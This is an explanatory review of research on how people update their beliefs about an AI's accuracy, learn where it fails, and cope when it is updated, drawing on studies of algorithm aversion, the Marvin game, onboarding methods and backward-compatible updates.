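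This result may instead mean that people are bad at forecasting their own reactions. Someone whose prior carries as much weight as 21 cases, but who answers the hypothetical questions as if it carried the weight of 10, will make a first update exactly half the prescribed size, even if they update correctly. Many participants had presumably used AI tools that correct grammar well, and they may have been reluctant to discount that experience because of a few failures in an online study. The researchers describe their accuracy levels as stylised, and an assistant that is wrong on 70% of sentences is unusual. Either way, people's reported beliefs approached the AI's true accuracy slowly, even though they saw the correct answer every time.

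### Carry-over from one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their beliefs about an AI across unrelated tasks. An opinion of the AI that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next (the coefficient was 0.296 in the main analysis and 0.432 in a simpler one).

Part of this carry-over could be optimism about AI in general, which would lead some people to give high numbers for every task, whatever happened in the one before. The experiment contains clear signs of such optimism. Participants rated their general trust in automation beforehand on a five-point scale, and their priors were about 8 points higher for each extra point of trust. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, which removes such stable differences, the carry-over nearly disappeared (0.041, with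 a standard error of 0.050). This check appears in the appendix but isn't discussed in the main text.

But the check underestimates carry-over, because each person contributed only two observations. Suppose someone enters an unusually high prior at the start of the second task. This makes the change from their second prior to their third look smaller, and it also tends to raise their belief at the end of the second task, since people adjust slowly. Together, these effects lower the within-person estimate, so a result near zero doesn't rule out real carry-over.

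Better evidence comes from the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task. The researchers randomised the task order, so general optimism can't explain an effect of that accuracy. The coefficient here was 0.088, which means that coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task raised the next prior by about 5 points. Participants updated slowly, so their beliefs differed by far less than the 60-point difference in accuracy. A half-speed user who starts at 0.70 with S = 10 would finish the 30% task at 0.60 and the 90% task at 0.75. Five points would be a third of that 15-point difference, which is close to the main estimate. Some carry-over is probably real, although the previous task's content may also have mattered, because grammar was always the task with the inaccurate AI.

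Carry-over is less clearly a mistake. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as rational, but the assistant was the same each time, and a system that fails at one task may well be poorly built for others, so a sensible user would carry over some of their opinion. How much depends on how closely the AI's accuracy on one task tracks its accuracy on another, which the researchers set themselves in this experiment by assigning the three accuracy levels. If a language model drafts excellent letters and also answers questions about medication, carrying over even a third of one's opinion from the letters to the medication answers could be dangerous.

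### Beliefs, self-confidence and delegation

In this experiment, participants who reported believing the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often. The effect was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about pictures, where people delegated a lot anyway.

Biswas and colleagues found that confidence in one's own ability reduced delegation to the AI, even with beliefs about the AI held constant. In the analysis that includes both, an extra 10 points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and an extra 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Both effects are well beyond what chance would produce. The researchers report the self-confidence effect correctly in their abstract, but in their introduction they write that self-confidence did not predict delegation once they controlled for beliefs about the AI.

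The abstract's version also makes more sense, because whether to hand over a task depends on whether the person or the AI is more likely to get it right. Someone who considered only the AI's accuracy would miss half of that comparison. Participants considered both, although there is no evidence here that their self-confidence was accurate.

### Reported beliefs that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that participants reported exactly the same belief as before after 67.3% of trials. After another 9%, their belief changed by less than five points. The average slope of about one half therefore reflects a majority of reports that didn't change at all and a minority that changed a good deal, rather than a small adjustment after every outcome.

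The slope was 0.494 across all the reports in this analysis. It rose to 0.682 when the researchers left out the sequences that a flat line described best. Among only the reports that changed, it was 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.831 to 1.081).

The 0.949 figure comes from cases selected by their outcome, so it can't show that people are nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they pay attention. Suppose the benchmark calls for a six-point drop on each of three occasions, and a user's private belief drops by zero, three and six points. Her total drop is half what it should be. If she moves the slider only for changes of five points or more, the data contain one movement, which matches the benchmark exactly. Biswas and colleagues make the same point and call the figure a description of the data, not an estimate of how people learn.

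A person's belief can also change while their report stays the same. Suppose a perfect Bayesian starts at 70 with S = 10 and always rounds to the nearest ten. After a success, her belief rises to 72.7 and she reports 70 again. After a failure, it falls to 63.6 and she reports 60. She appears to ignore successes and overreact to failures, even though she updates correctly after both. People may also leave a slider alone because they are tired of being asked, or because a change of two points doesn't seem worth entering.

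But rounding can't fully explain why some participants never changed their reports in all 30 trials. Their beliefs began about 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy, on average, and ended just as far away. Participants who changed their reports at least once began 30.5 points away and ended 21.1 points away, though the two groups had seen equally surprising feedback. A person who rounds to the nearest ten should still report a drop from 70 to 50, which is what the worked benchmark prescribes after the grammar task. So the people who never changed their reports either failed to learn or didn't report what they had learned. Checking whether they delegate less to a bad AI while their reports stay flat could distinguish these possibilities, but the reanalysis doesn't connect reports and delegation in this way.

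Participants were more likely to change their reports of the AI's accuracy the further an outcome was from what they had expected, and this surprise was the best predictor of a change. They were slightly less likely to change their reports after a success than after an equally surprising failure. Nearly 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task, compared with roughly 30% later on. Familiarity with AI, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not predict whose reports would stay the same.

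The researchers then fitted a set of candidate rules to each participant's ten reports on a task. Among rules that predict the whole sequence from the starting belief, a flat line best described 35.5% of sequences, a rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news best described 26.1%, and the standard Bayesian formula best described 0.9%. These percentages are uncertain, and ten trials are too few to tell what kind of learner a particular person is. When the researchers simulated sequences from the flat-line rule, they correctly identified the rule only 60% of the time. For the rule with separate learning rates, they did so only 40% of the time.

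The choice of design depends on which account is true. If users adjust their beliefs too little after each outcome, stronger evidence may help. If they usually don't register an outcome at all, showing them a running total may work better, because "wrong in seven of the last ten cases" is harder to overlook than the seventh separate error.

### First impressions

Under the benchmark, it doesn't matter whether the failures come early or late. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested whether this holds for people. Participants had to work out whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, using an AI that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The AI did well on the searches needed for some rules and poorly on those needed for others. Everyone received the same rules, but some participants saw the AI's strengths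 first and others saw its weaknesses first.

On this task, people who saw the AI's strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, but ended with a more accurate picture of what it could do. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, but underestimated the AI.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial judgement. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because participants chose their own searches, so a bad start could have changed what they saw afterwards. Someone who gives up on an AI early runs fewer searches and has fewer chances to see it succeed. Their belief would stay low even if they updated perfectly on everything they saw. Similarly, a doctor who stops opening a program's recommendations at work will not find out that it has improved.

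Slow updating would also make first impressions last longer. If many users adjust their beliefs in the first few cases and then stop, as the flat reports suggest, their final beliefs will still reflect those early cases. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others that fits this account, in which early errors lowered people's reliance and late errors lowered it only temporarily.

First impressions may also be stronger among people who know the subject. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants familiar with the domain continued to trust the system less after a bad start, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw later. This may be because only people who know the subject can recognise an early error without help. Such lasting first impressions would be a problem in hospitals and banks, where the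 people using AI are mostly experts.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study of training in which users look for an AI's faults, found a similar order effect and recommends that training should not leave people with a bad first impression. This is doubtful as general advice, because participants in the cooking study who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes. The better first impression depends on which error does more harm. Some initial suspicion is worth having if accepting a wrong recommendation can kill a patient and rejecting a right one adds ten minutes of checking.

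### Algorithm aversion

The best-known finding about errors seems inconsistent with slow updating. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than they are. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route to work shrugs it off, but many drivers would stop trusting a GPS that picked the same route.

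In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done on their course. Before the main task, one group watched an algorithm make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the algorithm's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

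In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the algorithm was more accurate than the human forecasters. But people who had watched it perform, even those who had seen it beat the human, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not watched it. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

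### Whether strong reactions and slow updating can both be true

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies use different standards. Dietvorst and colleagues compare the reaction to an algorithm with the reaction to a human, while Biswas and colleagues compare it with Bayes' rule. A person could react less to an algorithm's errors than Bayes' rule prescribes and still react more to them than to a human's errors.

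They also measure different things. Participants in the admissions study had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, and a small change in belief can reverse a choice like that. For example, someone who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and she is right 67% of the time will let the AI decide. If it makes one error and she updates at half speed, her estimate of the AI's accuracy falls to 66.8%, and she now prefers her own judgement for every remaining case. This can't be the whole explanation, because the participants also reported less confidence, but it shows why a large change in choices is poor evidence of a large change in belief.

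High expectations also make errors more damaging. Users often start with a high estimate of an AI's accuracy, and the higher the estimate, the more a failure should lower it. In the admissions study, people who had not seen the algorithm perform could still imagine that it was almost perfect, and seeing it perform corrected that belief. Some loss of confidence was therefore reasonable, but it was unreasonable for participants to then choose a forecaster they had just seen do worse.

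Some reactions in the Biswas data are stronger than the average suggests. If two thirds of reports don't change and surprising outcomes are most likely to change the rest, an occasional error can sharply lower someone's reported belief in the AI's accuracy, even though beliefs change slowly overall.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a related pattern in a much larger dataset, though the beliefs they measured were about a person in a photograph, not the AI's accuracy. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) In their experiment, 377 people judged from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then revise their judgment, which produced 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs. Participants who already held a firm belief hardly changed it when the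 AI confirmed it, but when the AI contradicted it, they changed it more, on average, than participants who had been unsure.

Kovach and colleagues' finding that near-certain participants changed their estimates more than unsure ones is hard to reconcile with the usual form of Bayes' rule for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the AI says "over 21" three times as often for people who are over 21 as for people who are not. Someone at 50% should then rise to 75%, but someone at 2% should rise only to about 6%. So people can be unresponsive to most advice and still respond strongly when it contradicts what they think. If something similar holds for beliefs about the AI itself, the errors that a confident user never expected will have the largest effect. This is an extrapolation, because participants in this experiment did not report any change in how accurate they thought the AI was after each photograph.

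More direct evidence suggests that people reduce their use of an AI gradually as its errors mount. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, where each success paid 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A participant who cared only about expected winnings, and who thought the AI would keep succeeding at the same rate, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one failure to five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 cents under this calculation.

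The calculation is rough, since participants had to write their own instructions for the AI and may have doubted they could do it well. But it fits slow updating better than sudden rejection. Errors on easy diagrams also did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to. Every participant saw at least one error, so the study could not detect a form of algorithm aversion in which people react most strongly to the first mistake of an AI they had thought perfect.

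Language models add a complication because they argue for their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer science, logic and probability questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the always-right chatbot, that share rose from 80% to 95%.

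In the fifth conversation, after four errors in a row, the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded 61% of students. The researchers had picked a question on which each student was unsure, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Some remaining trust was also reasonable, since on the benchmark someone who began at 0.70 with S = 10 would still put the chatbot's accuracy at 0.50 after four failures. It is harder to justify that many students gave in to its arguments even though they had noticed its record. Asked afterwards how often the advisor had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, students gave the always-wrong chatbot 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0. When students in a further experiment did not learn the correct answers, a chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how persuasive it was.

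Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advisers. Participants followed the chatbots more often, 83% of the time against 65%, which is the opposite of a general aversion to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues had made the narrower claim that machines lose more than humans by being wrong, and the experiment may agree with that. An always-right record helped the chatbots more than it helped the humans. Since the only other record in the experiment was right half the time, the same result also means that a mixed record hurt the chatbots more.

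## Learning and teaching where an AI fails

People can't tell which of an AI's recommendations to reject from its overall accuracy alone. If the doctor learns that her readmission program is correct for 80% of patients, she can decide whether to use it. But to override it for a particular patient, she needs to know which patients it gets wrong.

### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that two equally accurate AIs can be very different to work with, depending on their error boundaries. One property that matters is parsimony, which is how simply the error boundary can be described. A parsimonious boundary has a short description, such as "wrong about older patients with high blood pressure". If the AI is also wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure, the description needs two combinations, and a doctor who has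 noticed one may think she has found the whole pattern.

The other property is randomness, or stochasticity. If the program is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, its error boundary has no randomness. If it is right about one in ten of those young patients, the boundary is slightly random, and the doctor will sometimes see a success where she expected an error.

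Some of the randomness in an AI's errors comes from luck in the outcomes, and some comes from developers who keep the AI simple and accept more errors on unusual cases. Errors can also look random because the AI and the user have different information. For example, two patients may look identical to a doctor who can't see the trend in their lab results, while an AI that uses the trend is right about one and wrong about the other. Adding the trend to her screen would make the errors look more regular to her, but it would also give her another feature to keep track of, and the number of features a user sees matters too.

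### The Marvin game

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game. Players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each one was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended a decision. The player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

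Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Accepting therefore pays only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16). The table shows what people with different mental models would earn over 100 rounds if Marvin were right in exactly 80 of them, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| What the player does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings |
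|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | $0.00 |
| Rejects exactly the wrong advice | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Misses half the errors | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
| Rejects every error and a quarter of the right advice | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |

A player with a perfect mental model earns $3.20 from the AI, while a player who always accepts its advice earns nothing from it. The two imperfect players earn different amounts because each missed error costs as much as four needless rejections.

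By the same arithmetic, the more accurate AI isn't always the better one. If an AI were right 85% of the time but its errors followed no pattern, a player who accepted all its advice would earn $1.00 in 100 rounds. That is less than a player would earn with the 80% AI by catching only half its errors. The result depends heavily on the stakes. If accepting wrong advice cost 4 cents instead of 16, both players would earn $2.80.

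Bansal and colleagues hired 25 players for each version of the game. On average, players came closer to the best possible earnings as the rounds went on. They earned more when Marvin's errors were limited to one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they covered two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since each extra feature adds patterns that the errors might follow.

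With the number of visible features held constant, though, players did better when the single combination describing the AI's errors included more conditions. A longer description such as "small red circles" covers fewer objects than "circles", and Bansal and colleagues attribute the improvement to errors being more specific. Their advice to build AIs with simple error boundaries is therefore best read as advice to avoid several unrelated kinds of error.

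The researchers also varied how random Marvin's errors were. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description, but never wrong about the others. Players still learned, although more slowly, and the share who chose the best action eventually reached 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of those that didn't. In that version, the share stayed close to 50%.

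The boundary may have been easier to learn than this last result suggests, because players had little reason to use what they learned. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting its advice earns an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Someone who had worked out the pattern but hated losing 16 cents might reasonably press "compute" every time.

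The game also makes learning look easier than it is at work. Players got immediate feedback, the objects had only a few features, and players could always get the correct answer with one click. The researchers also removed the quarter of players with the worst results to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably removed some who tried and failed. So the comparisons between versions of the game are more useful than the absolute level of success.

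### Beliefs that are too narrow or too general

Bansal and colleagues trace how one player learned that her Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost money several more times. She then learned to override those too, made one more mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. She made most of her mistakes before round 45 and played perfectly once she had learned the full pattern. The researchers inferred her beliefs from her choices, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits as well.

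Her early belief was too narrow because it included a colour that had nothing to do with the errors. A belief can also be too general. If she had decided after her first loss that Marvin fails on everything small, she would have avoided all the later losses but given up 4 cents on each small square. Being too general is cheaper than being too narrow in this game, but it would be more expensive if overriding the AI took an hour of a specialist's time.

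Like a bad first impression, an over-general belief about where an AI fails can last a long time at work. A doctor who no longer follows the program's advice for any patient over 80 may never check whether that advice was right.

Researchers still know little about how common each kind of mistake is and which patterns of error lead to it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors paper published seven years after the Marvin experiments, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

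### What people expect before they have evidence

Marvin's players had no reason to expect errors on one shape rather than another. Most users of real AI systems expect some kinds of errors more than others, and these expectations affect what they learn from each error.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Among the third who never learned any real scores, those assigned to an AI estimated that it scored an average of 3.0 questions higher than they did, compared with 0.8 for those assigned to another person.

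The other participants saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates moved quickly toward those scores over the first four to six sets, then slowed, and had not reached them by the end. Even then, they rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above an equally good human.

Participants learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. After one round with a low-scoring AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. They ended up underrating the AI on its best topics and overrating it on its worst.

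The assumption is more reasonable than it looks, because the AI was unusual. The researchers chose a language model separately for each topic to match each AI's scores with a human's. This deliberately made the AI as uneven as a person, whereas a single real system might have been more consistent. Still, by the end participants had seen four sets of scores on each topic, which should have been enough to correct most of the error.

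Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people also expect an AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. On 414 problems from school maths tests, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and people solved 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether the AI would solve it. Participants then predicted how a human or the AI would do. For every 10 points by which a problem was harder for people, they lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 points for the AI. So they knew that an AI differs from a person, but they still lowered their predictions for the AI about half as much as for a human, when they should not have lowered them at all.

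This assumption distorts what people learn from errors. Participants lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Judging a pupil this way would be sensible, since a child who can't do long division probably can't do algebra, but it was a mistake with this AI. Current systems would solve far more of these problems, but people's expectations, which the experiment studied, may not have improved at the same rate.

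The effect isn't universal. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the difficulty of the failed diagrams made no reliable difference to the bids. But those participants had seen ten attempts, while those in the maths experiment judged the AI after a single result, when the problem's difficulty was one of the few things they could base their judgment on.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience removes the assumption. They asked 117 people to assign 60 problems to either humans or an AI, with feedback on each choice. Humans solved 78% of the problems in the easy half and 23% in the hard half. The AI solved 66% in each half, so the best policy was to give it only the hard problems. But people who assume that an AI finds the same problems hard as humans do will conclude that if it beats humans on hard problems, it must also beat them on easy ones. When the AI had a name and seemed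 to type its answers, 34% of participants were giving it every problem by the end, and 55% were choosing the best split. When it was presented as a plain "black box", 15% were giving it every problem and 73% were choosing the best split. Making an AI seem human may make it harder to learn where it fails.

In another experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot. These answers were all equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake and explain where to put the seat, or it might make a stranger one and recommend a brand of baby food. After seeing the more humanlike mistakes, 49% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after the stranger ones. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because parents rated most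 of the chatbot's answers as highly useful. A bizarre mistake may still justify some extra caution, since it shows that the AI can fail in ways the user would not have thought to check.

Users of a general-purpose language model must also guess how much its answer to one question indicates about how it will answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that an AI would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. The researchers trained a program to predict when people would. It predicted that an error in chemistry would change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television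 sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. The average predicted probability of a revision was higher after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.32).

Because of these habits, people can get worse results from a more capable AI. Vafa and colleagues compare an AI that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second AI solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with easier ones too and get wrong answers, whereas they would not have used the first AI for calculus at all.

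They also estimated how often this happens with real systems. Among eight language models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if people used an AI whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-4 came last if people required 99% confidence, which makes sense when an error does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But the differences at high stakes were tiny. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and no model scored above 0.397. At 90%, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.408.

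At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The expectations came from the program that predicts people's revisions, and the survey never told participants which AI they were judging. The calculus example is more convincing than these scores, which also describe systems that are now obsolete.

### How to teach an error boundary

The player who learned about small circles lost 16 cents on each mistake. A doctor who learns the same way risks harming patients, and she sees fewer errors to learn from as the AI improves. If it errs on one patient in fifty, she may need years to see enough errors to notice a pattern. A developer with thousands of past cases can find the pattern first and teach it to her before she starts using the AI. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a mostly automated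 way to do this.

The first step is to find regions (groups of similar cases) where users rely on the AI when they shouldn't or ignore it when they should rely on it. A list of the AI's errors isn't enough for this, because a lesson about blurry pictures adds nothing if users already override the AI on them. Mozannar and colleagues record how well people do alone and when they choose to use the AI, then look for regions where a different choice would prevent the most mistakes. Suppose users follow the AI on 100 night-time pictures and get 30 wrong, but would get only 12 wrong by themselves. Teaching them to ignore the AI there could prevent 18 mistakes. The method also sets limits on the size of a region and requires that the same choice be best for most of its cases.

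Next, a language model writes a description of the region that a person can use, based on captions of cases inside and outside it. The method then searches for cases that the description gets wrong and has the language model revise it. In one example, the region contained empty highways at night. The first description included night, highways and weather but left out the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention cars that aren't there. After the language model received the caption of a busy city street at night, it added that the highway was uncongested. Comparing the region with outside cases keeps the description from being too general. Without this comparison, the method described a set of pictures containing apples as "fruit".

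The user then tries a case from each region. She learns whether she and the AI were right, and sees the region's description, the recommended choice, both accuracy rates and a gallery of similar cases. Afterwards she repeats the lessons she got wrong. The lessons use examples because people seem to judge new cases partly by their similarity to ones they remember.

Finally, she decides on new cases without feedback. A good test should include cases just outside the region as well as inside it. Otherwise, a user who has learned to distrust the AI on all highways would score as well as one who has learned to distrust it only on empty highways at night.

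### What teaching has achieved

An earlier experiment shows how easily people draw the wrong lesson from good examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), people answered questions about short passages or handed them to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. One group of 50 worked through nine examples. For each example, they received feedback, saw similar cases and typical words from the region around it, and then wrote down a rule themselves, without being given a finished description.

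Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at people when it was only good at musicians. Fourteen of 50 succeeded with a rival method that highlighted important words but didn't show the surrounding region.

Overall, the taught group scored about the same as an untaught group, averaging 58.2 against 57.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely answers matched the correct ones. But only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which gave that group an advantage. Taught participants did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they gave to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

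Participants who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. This suggests that a correct mental model helps, but careful people may be better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even participants who wrote the right rules often didn't follow them.

Because the success rate was low, Mozannar and colleagues supplied written descriptions in their 2023 study. They tested the full method on two tasks, looking for traffic lights in blurred road pictures and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Each group had about 50 people.

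| Who decided | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no teaching | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after teaching | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice on when to use it, no teaching | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Teaching raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, making people with the AI more accurate than either alone. It made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than the participants that there was little to teach, and that GPT-3.5's answers often contained signs of uncertainty, such as an explanation that the question lacked necessary information.

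The traffic-light result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that descriptions of regions caused the gain. Another group received no descriptions and practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method. It reached 80.4%, and its 2.2-point difference from the full course could easily be due to chance. The "untaught" participants had also seen a card with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of picture, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights. The card gave them a rough description of the AI's error boundary, so teaching may help people who have no such description more than this experiment shows.

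### Descriptions at the moment of decision

A designer can also skip the lessons and show people a description of the AI's behavior when they reach a case it applies to. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues' contrast between hotel reviews and birds comes from this experiment. Each participant judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. For items in these two weak groups, some participants saw a line of text that gave the AI's accuracy on items of that type or named two classes it often confused.

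Describing an AI's failure to users can be more practical than fixing it. Cabrera and colleagues point out that retraining an AI to remove one failure often causes others, and that the necessary data may be expensive or hard to find. They recommend descriptions that are simple, cover common or serious failures, and help the user decide what to do instead of relying on the AI.

People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Adding descriptions to the AI made no statistically reliable difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. The clearest benefit was on two similar species of woodpecker, where people who saw only the AI's answers repeated errors that they would have avoided alone, and the descriptions prevented this. Participants who saw descriptions didn't trust the AI any more or less, so a trust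 questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

With hotel reviews, the descriptions didn't improve accuracy on the items they described. This is surprising because each review was either real or fake, so if an AI is right about only 20% of a group of reviews, a user who always chooses the opposite answer will be right about 80%. Someone who reversed the AI's advice in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, but participants averaged roughly 70%. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions weren't practical enough, since people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still couldn't tell whether a review was fake. A description such as "The AI is usually wrong about very short reviews, so choose the other answer" might have worked better.

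### When teaching fails

The review task shows that knowing where an AI fails is useful only to someone who has a better alternative. If there are only two options, the alternative may be the one the AI didn't choose. With ten species of bird, rejecting the AI's answer leaves nine, and the user has to know something about birds to choose among them. In medicine, the alternative may be another test or a colleague's opinion, and a lesson on where the AI fails is incomplete if it omits the alternative.

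Teaching also adds little when users can already see the errors. People classified about 90% of the satellite images correctly without help, so they noticed the AI's mistakes whether or not a description pointed them out.

Designers can also choose the wrong lessons because they know too little about their users. Mozannar and colleagues tested this in 2021 with simulated learners. When examples were chosen with full information about where a learner made mistakes, 30 of them brought the learner within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. Without that information, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points for an untaught learner. Real people may differ from simulated ones, but a hospital that buys an AI with a standard training course should ask which users' mistakes the course was designed to address.

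An AI is hardest to learn when its errors follow no describable pattern. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI with large, obvious weaknesses because they had found only a few small regions of error in one of the best question-answering systems of the time. Cabrera and colleagues also simulated their AI. Half of the participants missed the right rules even when the AI was perfect on some topics and very poor on others. A good modern AI is likely to be harder to learn, because its developers will have fixed the large weaknesses they could describe. The traffic-light study still found a benefit with a real AI, but that system was wrong on about one picture in five.

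If users cannot see anything that the remaining errors have in common, there is no rule to teach. As with the random errors that Schemmer and colleagues describe, users can then do little more than decide whether to follow the AI at all, based on how often it errs and how serious its errors are.

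## When the AI is updated after users have learned it

A user's knowledge of an AI's errors is useful only while the AI keeps making the same ones. Developers often replace an AI with a version that is more accurate on average but wrong in different cases. Users who rely on the new version as they did on the old one may then make worse decisions than before.

### How a more accurate AI can make decisions worse

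*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose readmission program improves from 95% to 98% accuracy. Suppose the old version is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and after a year the doctor can recognise the other 50. She decides those cases herself and gets them all right. The new version is right about 980 patients, including those 50, but it is wrong about 20 elderly patients, and the doctor has learned to trust the program's advice on elderly patients.

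| Patients | Old version | New version | What the doctor does | Her decision after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | Right | Right | Follows the program | Right |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | Follows the program | Wrong |
| 50 | Wrong | Right | Decides for herself | Right |

The AI has improved by three points, but the accuracy of the final decisions has fallen from 100% to 98%. The doctor no longer improves on the AI's accuracy, because the new version would have got her 50 difficult patients right anyway.

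This calculation generously assumes that she is right whenever she overrides the program, which requires her to judge each of the 50 patients afresh. If she is in the habit of reversing the program's answer for such patients, she will now be wrong about all 50 as well as the 20, and her accuracy will drop to 93%.

### Compatible updates

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to users' mental models. An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where that user trusts the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case the old version got right, regardless of any user's mental model.

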